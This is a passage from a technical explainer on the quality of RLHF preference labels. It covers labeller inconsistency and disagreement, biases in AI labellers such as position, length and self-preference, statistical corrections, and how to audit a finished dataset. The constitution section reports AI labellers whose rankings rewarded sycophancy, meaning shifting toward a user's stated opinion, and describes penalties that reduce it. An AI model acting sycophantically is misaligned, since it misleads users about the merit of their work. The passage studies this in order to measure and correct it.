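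This is a very small sample. Even if the 75 repeats were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, and it is wider because they come from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a failure to repeat the choice, so some of the 24 changes may have been to that answer rather than to the other response. And since everyone judged answers to their own questions, there is no measure of agreement between labellers to compare with the 68%.

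People seem to label more consistently when the task is more factual. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted news articles by topic twice, and the two rounds agreed with an alpha of about 0.80 (like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). Labellers in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gave stable ratings of how similar two responses were, even after a long delay and with the responses in reverse order.

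High self-agreement doesn't prove that a label is right. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses contracts that pay labellers partly for self-consistency, a measure that differences between people can't distort. But a labeller who always picks the longer response would get a perfect score on it.

### Answers without a preference behind them

An annotator who changes their answer may have been careless or had no preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) divide labels into four kinds and propose a different treatment for each.

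| Kind of label | Example from PRISM | Test | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the labeller has no preference but answers anyway | One person rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 | Ask again in a later session | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the labeller forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 | Change the wording but not the meaning | Ask better questions and interpret the answers with caution |
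| Measurement artefact: the form or the instructions distort the answer | One person rated a response that merely repeated the prompt 47 and 1 | Vary the order of responses; check whether groups understand the criteria alike | Fix the form or screen the labellers |
| Genuine preference | One person rated a response agreeing with a political statement 63 and 85 (real, but unsettled) | Check that it survives the other tests and predicts what the person does | Train on it, and represent differences between people |

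Repeating questions doesn't detect every artefact, because labellers can interpret a criterion differently and still answer consistently for months. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing labellers about how they understood the criteria, or testing statistically whether a question measures the same thing in different groups.

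The theory comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people answered almost at random when asked the same political question months apart. Later experiments found that people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering such questions, and that many preference labels are probably sound. They expect labels to be least reliable on questions of value.

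To test this on language-model data, the researchers looked for PRISM participants who had rated nearly identical responses to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of 683 cases (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The text was identical in 44 of those 136 cases, which the researchers classified as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 genuine preference.

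These numbers show that people contradict themselves, but they are weak evidence about why. The 44 cases are all contradictions, so they don't show that 57% of all PRISM's labels are non-attitudes. The classification also depended largely on the content. An inconsistent rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude because people have little reason to prefer one greeting to another. But PRISM's participants rated their opening responses alongside those of other models, so the same greeting might reasonably get a lower score when the other responses are better.

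The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. Labellers rated some pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the time a labeller's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0. The less consistent half of the labellers rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

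Purely random inconsistency shouldn't lean towards leniency like this. But arithmetic may explain part of the pattern, because someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. Removing labellers at random would also change some verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

Neither dataset includes pairwise choices between responses, which most reward models learn from. The memory study does, but its 24 changed answers are too few to divide among four categories. For now, the categories are most useful as a list of things to test. If labellers show low self-agreement on greetings, a developer can drop the greetings, but before dropping medical advice for the same reason, the developer should check whether labellers had the time and knowledge to judge it.

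### Mistakes that labellers repeat

A labeller who overlooks the same flaw twice will look consistent, and if other labellers overlook it too, they will all seem to agree. A confident tone is a well-known cause of such oversights. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo used language models to generate answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that it skewed how many factual errors labellers reported, though the models were much weaker than today's. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, say more broadly that pairwise comparisons tend to favour assertive responses, but they cite earlier work and report no new experiment. A developer can look for the problem by having someone fact-check a sample of pairs and comparing the results with the labels.

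Limited attention could explain why tone matters, since a labeller can notice confidence at a glance but may need ten minutes to check a claim. In Xing's model, described earlier, attention multiplies the effect that a difference in value has on the choice. The number of labels needed to tell which response is better then grows as:

labels needed ∝ 1 / (attention² × difference in value²)

If labellers give a flaw a tenth of the attention it needs, a developer needs about 100 times as many labels to detect it. If labellers also tend to choose the confident-sounding answer, even an unlimited number of labels may not be enough.

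For preference labels, the idea that attention varies from pair to pair is still mostly an assumption, since the cycles in Chatbot Arena's votes have other possible explanations. The direct measurements come from a simpler task, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in closeness influenced the most sensitive person's choices six times as strongly as the least sensitive person's. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not.

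Xing therefore recommends recording response times, which takes almost no extra effort. Response times may be harder to interpret for text than for bars. A labeller can see everything relevant about a bar at once, but one who never notices a false claim in the fourth paragraph of a text may choose as quickly as one who sees an obvious difference.

Labellers may also change during a session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under strain, for instance after reading many messages about abuse or suicide, may begin to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a share f of the labels comes from people in this state, and the state raises a response's chance of winning by δ, then:

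average chance of winning = usual chance + f × δ

When f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a response that would normally win half its comparisons wins 53%. Labellers who share an employer and a schedule may also make similar errors. In the researchers' illustrative calculation, 1,000 people in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent people.

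All these numbers are hypothetical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure preference labels, and the evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation. A company with timestamps and labeller identities could test the idea by checking whether choices on comparable pairs drift after a run of distressing prompts. Randomising the order of prompts would make the test much more convincing, because otherwise the pairs may also change over the session.

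### How labellers read

Studies of eye and mouse movements show which parts of a response labellers look at. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people with at least a master's degree as they read and compared short responses averaging 58 words. Their eyes never rested on about half of the words, though readers normally skip many short and predictable words. The participants spent slightly more time per word on responses that the original dataset's labellers had rejected, but this doesn't show how participants read the responses they rejected themselves.

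de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, studied 300 crowdworkers with a cheaper method. They blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, so that people had to move the mouse over words to read them. Three people judged each pair, with an alpha of 0.25. They skipped more words in the response they rejected, and mostly towards the end. An error in the last paragraph of a long answer is therefore easier to miss than one in the first.

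Skipping doesn't explain the low agreement, though. Labellers who disagreed read about as much of the text (57%) as those who agreed (58%). They switched between the two responses more often, while those who agreed re-read more in general. A developer could use repeated switching as a sign that a labeller was unsure, but not as proof that the label was careless.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to follow the gaze of crowdworkers chatting with recent models. On average, people paid most attention to the early part of a response, and read the left response faster than the right one. Some read steadily to the end, while others barely read at all. A model that used gaze and mouse movements predicted people's choices correctly 64% of the time, compared with 55% for models that used only the text. The researchers picked the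 50 most useful features from the full dataset before testing, so the 64% is probably somewhat too high.

### Where labellers want different things

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of disagreement in preference data, attributes most of it to taste. The study examined individual labels from two datasets in which several people labelled every pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labels each, two from crowdworkers and two from people with a relevant graduate degree (*ResponseRank*, 2025). HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five labels each, including the contested pairs that NVIDIA originally left out.

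The researchers counted a pair as divided if labellers preferred different responses and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. The researchers then read samples of divided pairs and recorded one or more likely causes for each.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several reasonable interpretations | 20% | 22% |
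| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words of considerations and another wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the person. Either answer could suit some readers. Labellers also disagreed about refusals, especially in MultiPref, where they differed on whether the model should refuse and how a refusal should sound.

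Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than error. The table makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, and when three of them classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was only about 0.59 (kappa). When two responses differ greatly in length, annotators may disagree because they have settled tastes, or because each person's choice changes from week to week. No annotator judged the same pair twice, so we can't tell which explanation is right from the data.

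Ordinary reward models' scores barely reflect disagreement between labellers, whatever its cause. One model, trained on average ratings from HelpSteer2, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when labellers agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when most saw a tie. When labellers strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34, much closer to the gap for agreement than for ties. A policy trained with these scores would learn one side's preference almost as strongly as if all the labellers shared it.

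### Averages over hidden groups

Suppose that 60% of users want the short answer about necklaces and 40% want the long one. The short answer's score is 2 points higher than the long one's for the first group and 2 points lower for the second. The short answer then wins 58% of comparisons (0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 12%), and a Bradley–Terry model fitted without group information scores it 0.31 points higher, which matches neither group's preference. Reinforcement learning on these scores may still train the model to give everyone short answers, and adding a third response to the comparisons can change which answer leads, as the Borda result showed.

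A single score can't distinguish users who disagree from users who don't care. If half of users preferred a long answer and half preferred a short one, the two answers would get the same score, as they would if no user cared about length. The chatbot should find out what the user wants when preferences are divided, but it can write either answer when users don't care.

The easiest remedy is to keep every label with an anonymous code for its annotator. Xu and colleagues urge developers to release labels in this form, as NVIDIA eventually did for HelpSteer2. But separate labels don't help if the reward model doesn't account for the disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on majority votes and on all the individual labels, then measured how well each could identify pairs that strongly divided annotators. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models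 scored 0.46 on MultiPref with majority votes and 0.44 with individual labels.

They got better results by predicting a distribution. Their model gives each response an average score μ and a spread σ. For a pair, it converts the distribution of the score difference into the probability of each possible label:

- a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie
- a difference from 0.5 to 1.5, in either direction, is a slight preference
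- a larger difference is a strong preference

If the difference averages 0 with a spread of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of labellers will call a tie. If it averages 0 with a spread of 2, the model predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will strongly prefer one response. On MultiPref, this model predicted labels as accurately as the ordinary one (66%) and scored 0.62 at identifying divided pairs. An earlier method, which learned averages and spreads from choices alone, was only 53% accurate. Ties and strength of preference are therefore worth collecting.

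A score of 0.62 is still a modest improvement on guessing. A developer also can't tell from the spread who disagrees, or whether the same people would disagree tomorrow. To predict what a particular person wants, the developer has to model labellers separately. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk mention two earlier examples: jury learning, which keeps dissenting views instead of merging them into a majority label, and a study that found models of individual labellers can do better than majority votes on subjective tasks.

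Fitting a separate model to each person takes many labels from that person, and a new user has provided none. The developer must then ask the user what they prefer, or guess from the preferences of people who seem similar. For length and format, asking is usually easier. Separate models are also a poor way to handle factual errors, because a labeller who reliably misses false claims is not helped by a chatbot that makes them.

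### Dividing a budget between repeats and new pairs

Most of a training budget should normally go to new pairs. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer the shorter of two responses, using N pairs with K independent labels each. The variance of the estimate is:

variance = (variation between pairs + variation between labels on the same pair / K) / N

If the budget allows B labels in total, N is B / K, and the formula becomes:

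variance = (K × variation between pairs + variation between labels on the same pair) / B

The budget needed for a given precision is smallest when each pair gets one label. If the variance is 0.05 between pairs and 0.20 between labels on the same pair, five labels per pair require 1.8 times the budget. But with one label per pair, the developer can't tell which pairs people disagree on, or whether a labeller would give the same answer twice, so a small part of the budget should go towards measuring both.

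For a budget of 10,000 labels, a reasonable plan would be:

1. **Pilot (1,400 labels).** Five people judge each of 200 pairs, chosen to cover the main types of prompt. At least several days later, the same people repeat 400 of these judgements with the responses in swapped positions. They can't see their earlier answers, and the form allows ties.
2. **Diagnosis.** The developer compares self-agreement with agreement between labellers, for each type of prompt where there are enough repeats, and has an expert check the facts in some of the pairs.
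3. **Training data (6,600 labels).** Each new pair gets one label, stored with the labeller's code, the time taken and the strength of preference.
4. **Test data (2,000 labels).** Five people judge each of 400 further pairs, and the developer keeps all their labels.

The diagnosis determines how to collect the training data. If people mostly agree with their own earlier labels and with one another, and the expert finds few errors, the developer can go ahead. If people agree with themselves but not with one another, they may have understood the instructions differently, so the developer should interview a few of them. If they did understand the task, their tastes differ, and it makes sense to have each person judge more pairs so that the model can learn those tastes.

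If annotators contradict their own earlier labels on the same pairs, the developer should give some of them more time and help with checking facts. If their answers become more stable, the problem was attention. If not, they probably have no strong preference on those pairs, and the money is better spent on other pairs.

Repeat labels are cheap compared with a bad dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates that a human-labelled pair costs $0.10 to $0.70, so 400 repeats would cost $40 to $280, although specialist vendors charge far more. No study has tested these proportions. A developer who expects strong disagreement should enlarge the pilot.

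Test data may need many more labels per pair. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for comparisons of two AI models on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer ratings on more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of ratings per item rises if the analysis accounts for the same people rating many items, from 40 to 100 for one safety dataset.

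Five labels per pair are enough to estimate how much disagreement a test set contains, but not to classify a single pair. When the population is evenly divided, five people will still vote 4–1 or 5–0 more than a third of the time. The developer should collect more labels for a pair before relying on it, starting with close votes on safety or medical questions. On those questions, an even split may mean that half the labellers missed something dangerous.

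## Using AI models as labellers

Many developers ask a language model which response is better, because people are slow to compare two long answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), which used deliberately difficult prompts, people took 419 seconds per pair on average. At that speed, 10,000 labels would take more than 1,100 hours. The cost of calling language models in the study was negligible.

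Most public preference pairs now seem to have no human label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. It put every pair with an original human label into one pool, and the second pool held tens of millions. This is one team's collection from mid-2025, and some labels in the second pool may come from automatic rules rather than AI models. New human-labelled datasets such as Community Alignment still appear, but they are much smaller.

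### How GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback

GPT-4 produced all the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset used in several of the experiments discussed earlier. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it with 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Two of these test truthfulness, and the others supply user conversations, general instructions and standard language tasks. The researchers added no conversations about safety.

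For each prompt, UltraFeedback drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to Alpaca 7B. The pool included several sizes of some models, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that the same style would appear in both good and bad answers. Each model also received a randomly chosen principle to follow, which added variety.

GPT-4 then read all four responses in one request and scored each from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty about uncertainty, and helpfulness. The researchers gave it a written description of each score and required it to explain its scores. They then averaged each response's four scores and marked the one with the higher average in each pair as chosen. Four responses make six pairs, so the prompts could have produced about 384,000 pairs. The dataset has 340,025, presumably because the other pairs were tied.

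Averaging the four aspect scores gives each aspect equal weight, although GPT-4 never judged how to trade them off. Suppose response A scores 5, 2, 4 and 5, and response B scores 3, 5, 4 and 3, with truthfulness as the second score. A wins by 4.0 to 3.75, despite its false claims. If truthfulness counted double, B would win by 4.0 to 3.6. Because the dataset includes the separate scores, another developer can change the weights without paying for new labels.

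GPT-4's judgements matched people's about as well as people matched one another. When three students compared 400 pairs, with ties allowed, GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human choices in four other datasets with 66.8% accuracy. Adding human-labelled training data raised this to 71.0%, but almost all of the gain came on the three datasets that supplied the extra data. Accuracy on the fourth rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

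### Less noise, but shared errors

AI labellers are more consistent than people. On the 300 pairs in *TaP*, they agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with almost 80% for people. But consistency removes only part of the error. If K labels on a pair share a bias, then:

expected squared error of their average = shared error² + independent variance / K

Adding more labels reduces only the part of the error that the labels don't share. If the errors of any two labels have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a thousand labels reduces error about as much as averaging two independent ones.

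We can't tell from high agreement how large the shared error is, but Cui and colleagues provide some evidence. They trained a chatbot using UltraFeedback, then had people, GPT-4 and Claude 3 compare its answers with another model's on the same 266 prompts. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained chatbot's answer.

| Test set | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 78.5% | 83.9% | 95.1% |
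| Evol-Instruct | 68.1% | 57.1% | 59.6% |
| UltraChat | 46.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Average | 64.3% | 67.3% | 76.1% |

On each of the three test sets, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were either both above the human figure or both below it, although different companies trained them. GPT-4's average looks accurate only because its errors partly cancel out. Each set had only about 90 prompts, so some of this could be chance. Both models are also far weaker than current ones.

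*Skywork-Reward-V2* found a similar problem at a much larger scale. In an early version, adding 12 million pairs with their original labels produced a reward model no better than one trained on a small starting set. Later, the developers reversed the labels on many of the pairs they had discarded and added them to the training data, which raised the average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that those labels were wrong more often than right, since reversing random labels wouldn't have helped.

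Consistent labels from an AI can also hide real disagreement among people. When people are divided over a pair of responses, their split votes limit the gap between the scores the reward model learns to give the two responses. If an AI labeller picks the same response every time, the training loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the reward model's scores come to represent a divided preference as a certainty.

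### Order, length and self-preference

An AI labeller may favour whichever response comes first. Cui and colleagues found that SteamSHP, a small model trained to compare responses, chose the first response in about two thirds of cases on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data. It picked the response that people preferred 72.0% of the time when that response came first and 38.8% when it came second. A current labeller may be much less biased, so a developer should measure the effect by submitting a few hundred pairs in both orders. Randomising the order turns the bias into noise. Judging each pair in both orders, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes most of the effect.

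Neither remedy works for length or style, because both stay the same wherever the response appears. The best recent figures are for reward models, which many projects use as labellers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports results on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer a correct answer to a subtly wrong one. INF-ORM, with 70 billion parameters, was right 80.0% of the time when the styles matched and 54.0% when the wrong answer had the better style. The main 8-billion-parameter model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series fell only from 95.0% to 86.5%. These figures cover style in general, but the padded answers discussed earlier show that reward models can also favour length alone.

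Self-preference means favouring responses from one's own model family. UltraFeedback may have this bias because GPT-4 both labelled responses and wrote some of them. If the models for each prompt were drawn uniformly from the pool, GPT-4 wrote one of the four responses to about 24% of the prompts, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 wrote at least one for about 43%. GPT models scored highest on all four aspects, but they were probably also the best models in the pool, so we can't tell from the scores how much GPT-4 favoured its own style. GPT-4 also wrote most of the principles given to the other models.

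A labeller's bias towards its own model family depends on both the response stage and the label stage. Suppose people like answers from family F and from its rivals equally, but a labeller from F adds 0.5 to the log-odds of its own family's answers. Those answers then win 62% of the time, instead of the 50% they would win with an unrelated labeller, and the reward model learns to reward their mannerisms. If the pool contained no answers from F, the labeller would have much less opportunity to favour its own style.

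When the labeller and the model being trained come from the same family, it is better to change the labeller, because the developer needs that model's responses. Reward models used as labellers need the same care, since they slightly favour the model they were built on. Using a labeller from another family reduces self-preference, but different families can still share other errors, as GPT-4 and Claude 3 did.

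### Labels guided by a constitution

Developers can also give an AI labeller a constitution, which is a written set of principles for good behaviour. *From Constitutions to Control* tested this on three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, using Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. With the full constitution in its prompt, each model ranked sets of candidate responses, many of which it had generated itself. Each model also scored the responses on 89 specific behaviours, which the researchers selected from 329 that Claude had helped them derive from the constitution.

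They then fitted a simple reward model to about 800 rankings from each model:

s(p, r) = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

The weights show what the rankings rewarded. To measure sycophancy, the researchers used prompts that asked for feedback on a poem or mathematical solution and said whether the user liked it. The grading model compared each response with a new response to the same request with the opinion removed. Any shift towards the user's opinion counted as sycophancy, so deserved praise did not.

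With the same constitution, the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, so Gemma's labels favoured sycophancy while GPT-OSS's penalised it. Gemma's positive weight may partly reflect a related behaviour, such as warmth, because the 89 behaviours overlap.

One repair subtracts a penalty for sycophancy from the reward, along with a penalty for deliberately contradicting the user. The researchers used the new reward to select the best candidate response to each prompt, then fine-tuned the models on the selected responses. They then compared a model's rating of a text, out of five, when the user liked the text and when the user disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the gap between these ratings in all three models, even for written arguments, which were not in the training data. Some of the gap remained even at the strongest penalty.

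The researchers also constrained the signs of the weights, so that desirable behaviours could not lower the reward and undesirable ones could not raise it. They repeated their experiments with this version and got qualitatively similar results. However, a constraint does less than a penalty, because a weight on sycophancy that would have been positive will usually end up at zero, where sycophancy neither raises nor lowers the reward.

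Restricting the reward model to listed behaviours also helped with a bias that the researchers introduced deliberately, by changing hiring labels to favour gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and applied it to film recommendations too. Models trained with the 89-behaviour reward changed little, because none of its scores measured which gender a response favoured. However, such a reward model also can't reward good qualities missing from its list. All these experiments selected from fixed sets of responses, and errors in the scores would have a larger effect under reinforcement learning.

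### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Another approach is to measure the AI labeller's bias and subtract it. Suppose an AI labeller prefers the longer response in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On a further 500 pairs that people also label, it prefers the longer response 72% of the time and people do so 57% of the time. Its bias is about 15 points, so people would probably choose the longer response in about 55% of the 10,000 pairs.

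Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to the DPO training loss:

corrected loss = average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average over the human-labelled pairs of [weight × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)]

The weight is 1 if the responses in both sets come from the same model. Otherwise, human-labelled pairs that resemble those in the large set get more weight. The method assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy can represent the true scores, and that the human-labelled responses overlap with those in the large set. The prompts in both sets must come from the same mix, because the weights adjust only for responses. A second version does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption.

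In Xia and colleagues' theory, the number of human labels needed is proportional to how often the AI labeller disagrees with people. A labeller that disagrees on 10% of pairs requires a quarter as many human labels as one that disagrees on 40%. The savings can be small when disagreement is common. In the example with 500 pairs, if the AI labeller and people disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, the same as using the human labels alone. That much disagreement is normal for preference labels, even between people.

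To test the method, Xia and colleagues took three datasets, reversed 40% of the labels at random, and restored the original labels on a fifth of the pairs. In another test, a small Qwen model gave the AI labels and a larger one gave labels in place of people. Their labels matched on 62% of pairs. The win rates in the table are comparable only within a row because the opponents differ between rows.

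| Task and source of errors | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Mixed labels, corrected | All original or "human" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random errors | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random errors | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random errors | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, errors by a small AI model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed 77% to 92% of the gap when the errors were random reversals, but only 60% when they came from an AI model. The AI model's errors are closer to the real problem, because random reversals are noise rather than bias.

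These tests also lack a comparison with training on the human-labelled pairs alone. For closely matched responses, a label with a 40% chance of being reversed carries about 4% as much information as a correct one, since (1 − 2 × 0.4)² = 0.04. In the first three rows, the restored fifth of the labels may therefore have supplied most of the information.

### Sending only some pairs to people

Human labels could be more useful on the pairs that an AI labeller gets wrong, if a developer can find them. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on AI labels and sort the pairs by how strongly its scores support each label. They keep the labels with the strongest support and reverse those that the scores contradict most strongly. People label some of the doubtful pairs ranked next to the reversed ones, and the process repeats with a new reward model. On HH-RLHF and a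 summarisation dataset, this method matched the accuracy of full human labelling using 6% to 7% as many human labels.

The method is likely to miss biases that the AI labeller applies consistently. If the labeller always prefers longer answers, the reward model learns to do the same, and the resulting wrong labels look well supported. Xu and colleagues ask people to check some of the best-supported labels, but this sample is less than 0.1% of the data. Checking it would reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task but could easily miss a moderate bias.

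Disagreement between AI labellers is another possible signal. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people checked 100 pairs of grammar corrections that three AI labellers had judged. Where people reached a consensus, it matched the AI label on 24 of 31 pairs with a unanimous AI vote and 11 of 19 with a split vote, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearer result is that people reached a consensus on 62% of the unanimous pairs and only 38% of the split ones. Some pairs that split the AI labellers are therefore also hard for people to decide, and a single human label won't settle them.

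### People who label with AI tools

People can also use AI to help them label while making the final decision themselves. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tested three ways for people to check existing labels. The starting reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What people could use | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
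| The same, plus search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | 3.2 |

Differences between the three sets of pairs could by themselves account for up to 0.6 points, so the gain without help may be zero. In a separate comparison, AI labellers working alone added 0.1 points and human checking added 2.3. Showing the AI labellers similar pairs with human labels improved their result by 0.9 points. The developers couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models at scale, so current AI labellers might narrow the gap.

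People had to search when checking facts and have an AI model run any code, but they were not allowed to leave the whole decision to AI. However, they were guided by the AI-written notes on what to look for, which is another way the AI model's preferences could influence the labels. The developers also acknowledge that following set criteria may miss minority preferences.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, people marked the passages they liked and disliked, and a language model rewrote the disliked ones. This took 9% longer than a simple comparison and produced an average of 10.4 preference pairs instead of one. But the rewritten version always counts as better, so a reward model may learn to give higher scores to text that resembles the rewriting model's output.

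### Choosing between human, AI and mixed labels

AI labels are easiest to justify where someone can check them, as with code, facts and explicit instructions. The people who check them should have search and AI tools, since checking without these added little in the Skywork experiment. For advice, humour and contested values, the labels should come from the people the chatbot will serve. An AI labeller can predict their choices, but checking those predictions requires human labels.

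For a large general dataset, a mixture of AI and human labels makes the most sense. An AI model from a different family than the policy can label most pairs, with the order of responses randomised. People should label a random sample of all pairs, including those with high-confidence AI labels, where shared errors are hardest to notice. The rest of the human labelling budget can go to pairs with low-confidence AI labels. An even split between the random sample and the low-confidence pairs is a reasonable start, though no study has tested it. The two groups need separate records, because a bias estimate based on the low-confidence pairs would make the AI labeller look worse than it is.

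## Auditing a finished dataset to find which stage a bias came from

Developers often discover a bias only after training, for example when they notice that the reward model gives long answers high scores. By then the prompts, responses and labels are in one file, and any of them could be the cause. To find out which, a developer can collect a little more data with one stage changed and the other two unchanged, then check whether the bias changes.

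### Changing one stage at a time

Labels are the easiest stage to change, because other people can judge the same pairs. Changing the responses takes more work, because the developer also has to collect new labels from the same pool of labellers, with the same instructions and form as before. Changing the prompts requires new labels collected in the same way, as well as new responses from the same models and settings.

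| What changes | If the bias shrinks | If the bias stays | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on the same pairs | The original labellers, instructions or form contributed to it | It comes from the pairs, or both groups of labellers share it | Labels |
| Responses to the same prompts | The choice of models, sampling or pairing contributed to it | It comes from the prompts or labels, or the new responses have the same fault | Responses and labels |
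| Prompts | The mix of requests or their writers contributed to it | It comes from the responses or labels, or the new prompts have the same fault | Prompts, responses and labels |

Zhang and colleagues used this design to compare three sources of responses, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used it in their experiment on who judges which prompts.

The test with new labels corresponds to a formal definition from Xia and colleagues, who call an AI labeller biased if its probability of preferring a response differs from people's for the same prompt and pair of responses. The same definition works for any two groups of labellers, such as crowdworkers and doctors. The comparison shows only that the groups differ, so the developer still has to decide which group the dataset should follow.

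The original pool should relabel some pairs too, because its labels can change even when the pairs don't. Suppose the longer response won 65% of the time at first and wins 61% when the same pool judges the pairs again. A result of 60% from new labellers would then be weak evidence that the two pools differ. With 400 pairs, the margin of error on a share near 60% is about five points either way.

Sometimes a bias depends on two stages together, like an AI labeller's preference for answers from its own model family. Changing either the labeller or the pool of models removes it, so both tests come out positive, and the developer can choose whichever is easier to change. Two stages can also contribute to a bias separately. If longer responses are usually better and labellers also like length, changing one stage leaves part of the bias in place.

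### Splitting one figure between responses and labels

An auditor can make a first estimate from the existing records before anyone pays for a new test. Suppose the longer response won in 650 of 1,000 pairs, and an expert who can't see the labels decides which response in each pair is better.

| Better response, according to the expert | Pairs | Wins for the longer response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
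| The longer one | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| The shorter one | 400 | 170 | 42.5% |

Assume that length and quality each add a fixed amount to the log-odds that a response wins:

length + quality = log(480 / 120) = 1.39

length − quality = log(170 / 230) = −0.30

Half the sum of the two equations gives 0.54 for length, and half their difference gives 0.84 for quality. If length had no effect, the longer response would win 70% of the 600 pairs and 30% of the 400, for a total of 540 wins, or a 54% win rate.

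The longer response won 65% of the time, 15 points above an even split. About 4 of those points come from the responses, because the longer one was better more often, and these would remain with ideal labellers. The other 11 come from the labels. The order of the calculation hardly matters, because if the developer instead balances the pairs first, so that the longer response is better in exactly half of them, its win rate falls to 61%, which again gives 4 points to the responses and 11 to the labels.

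With this many pairs, the margin of error on the length effect is about 0.14 either way. The assumptions are a bigger worry.

This split is accurate only if the expert's choices are right. If the expert picks the wrong response in 10% of pairs at random, correcting for those errors attributes about 6 points to the responses and 9 to the labels. An expert who also likes long answers would hide some of the labellers' bias by judging padded answers to be better.

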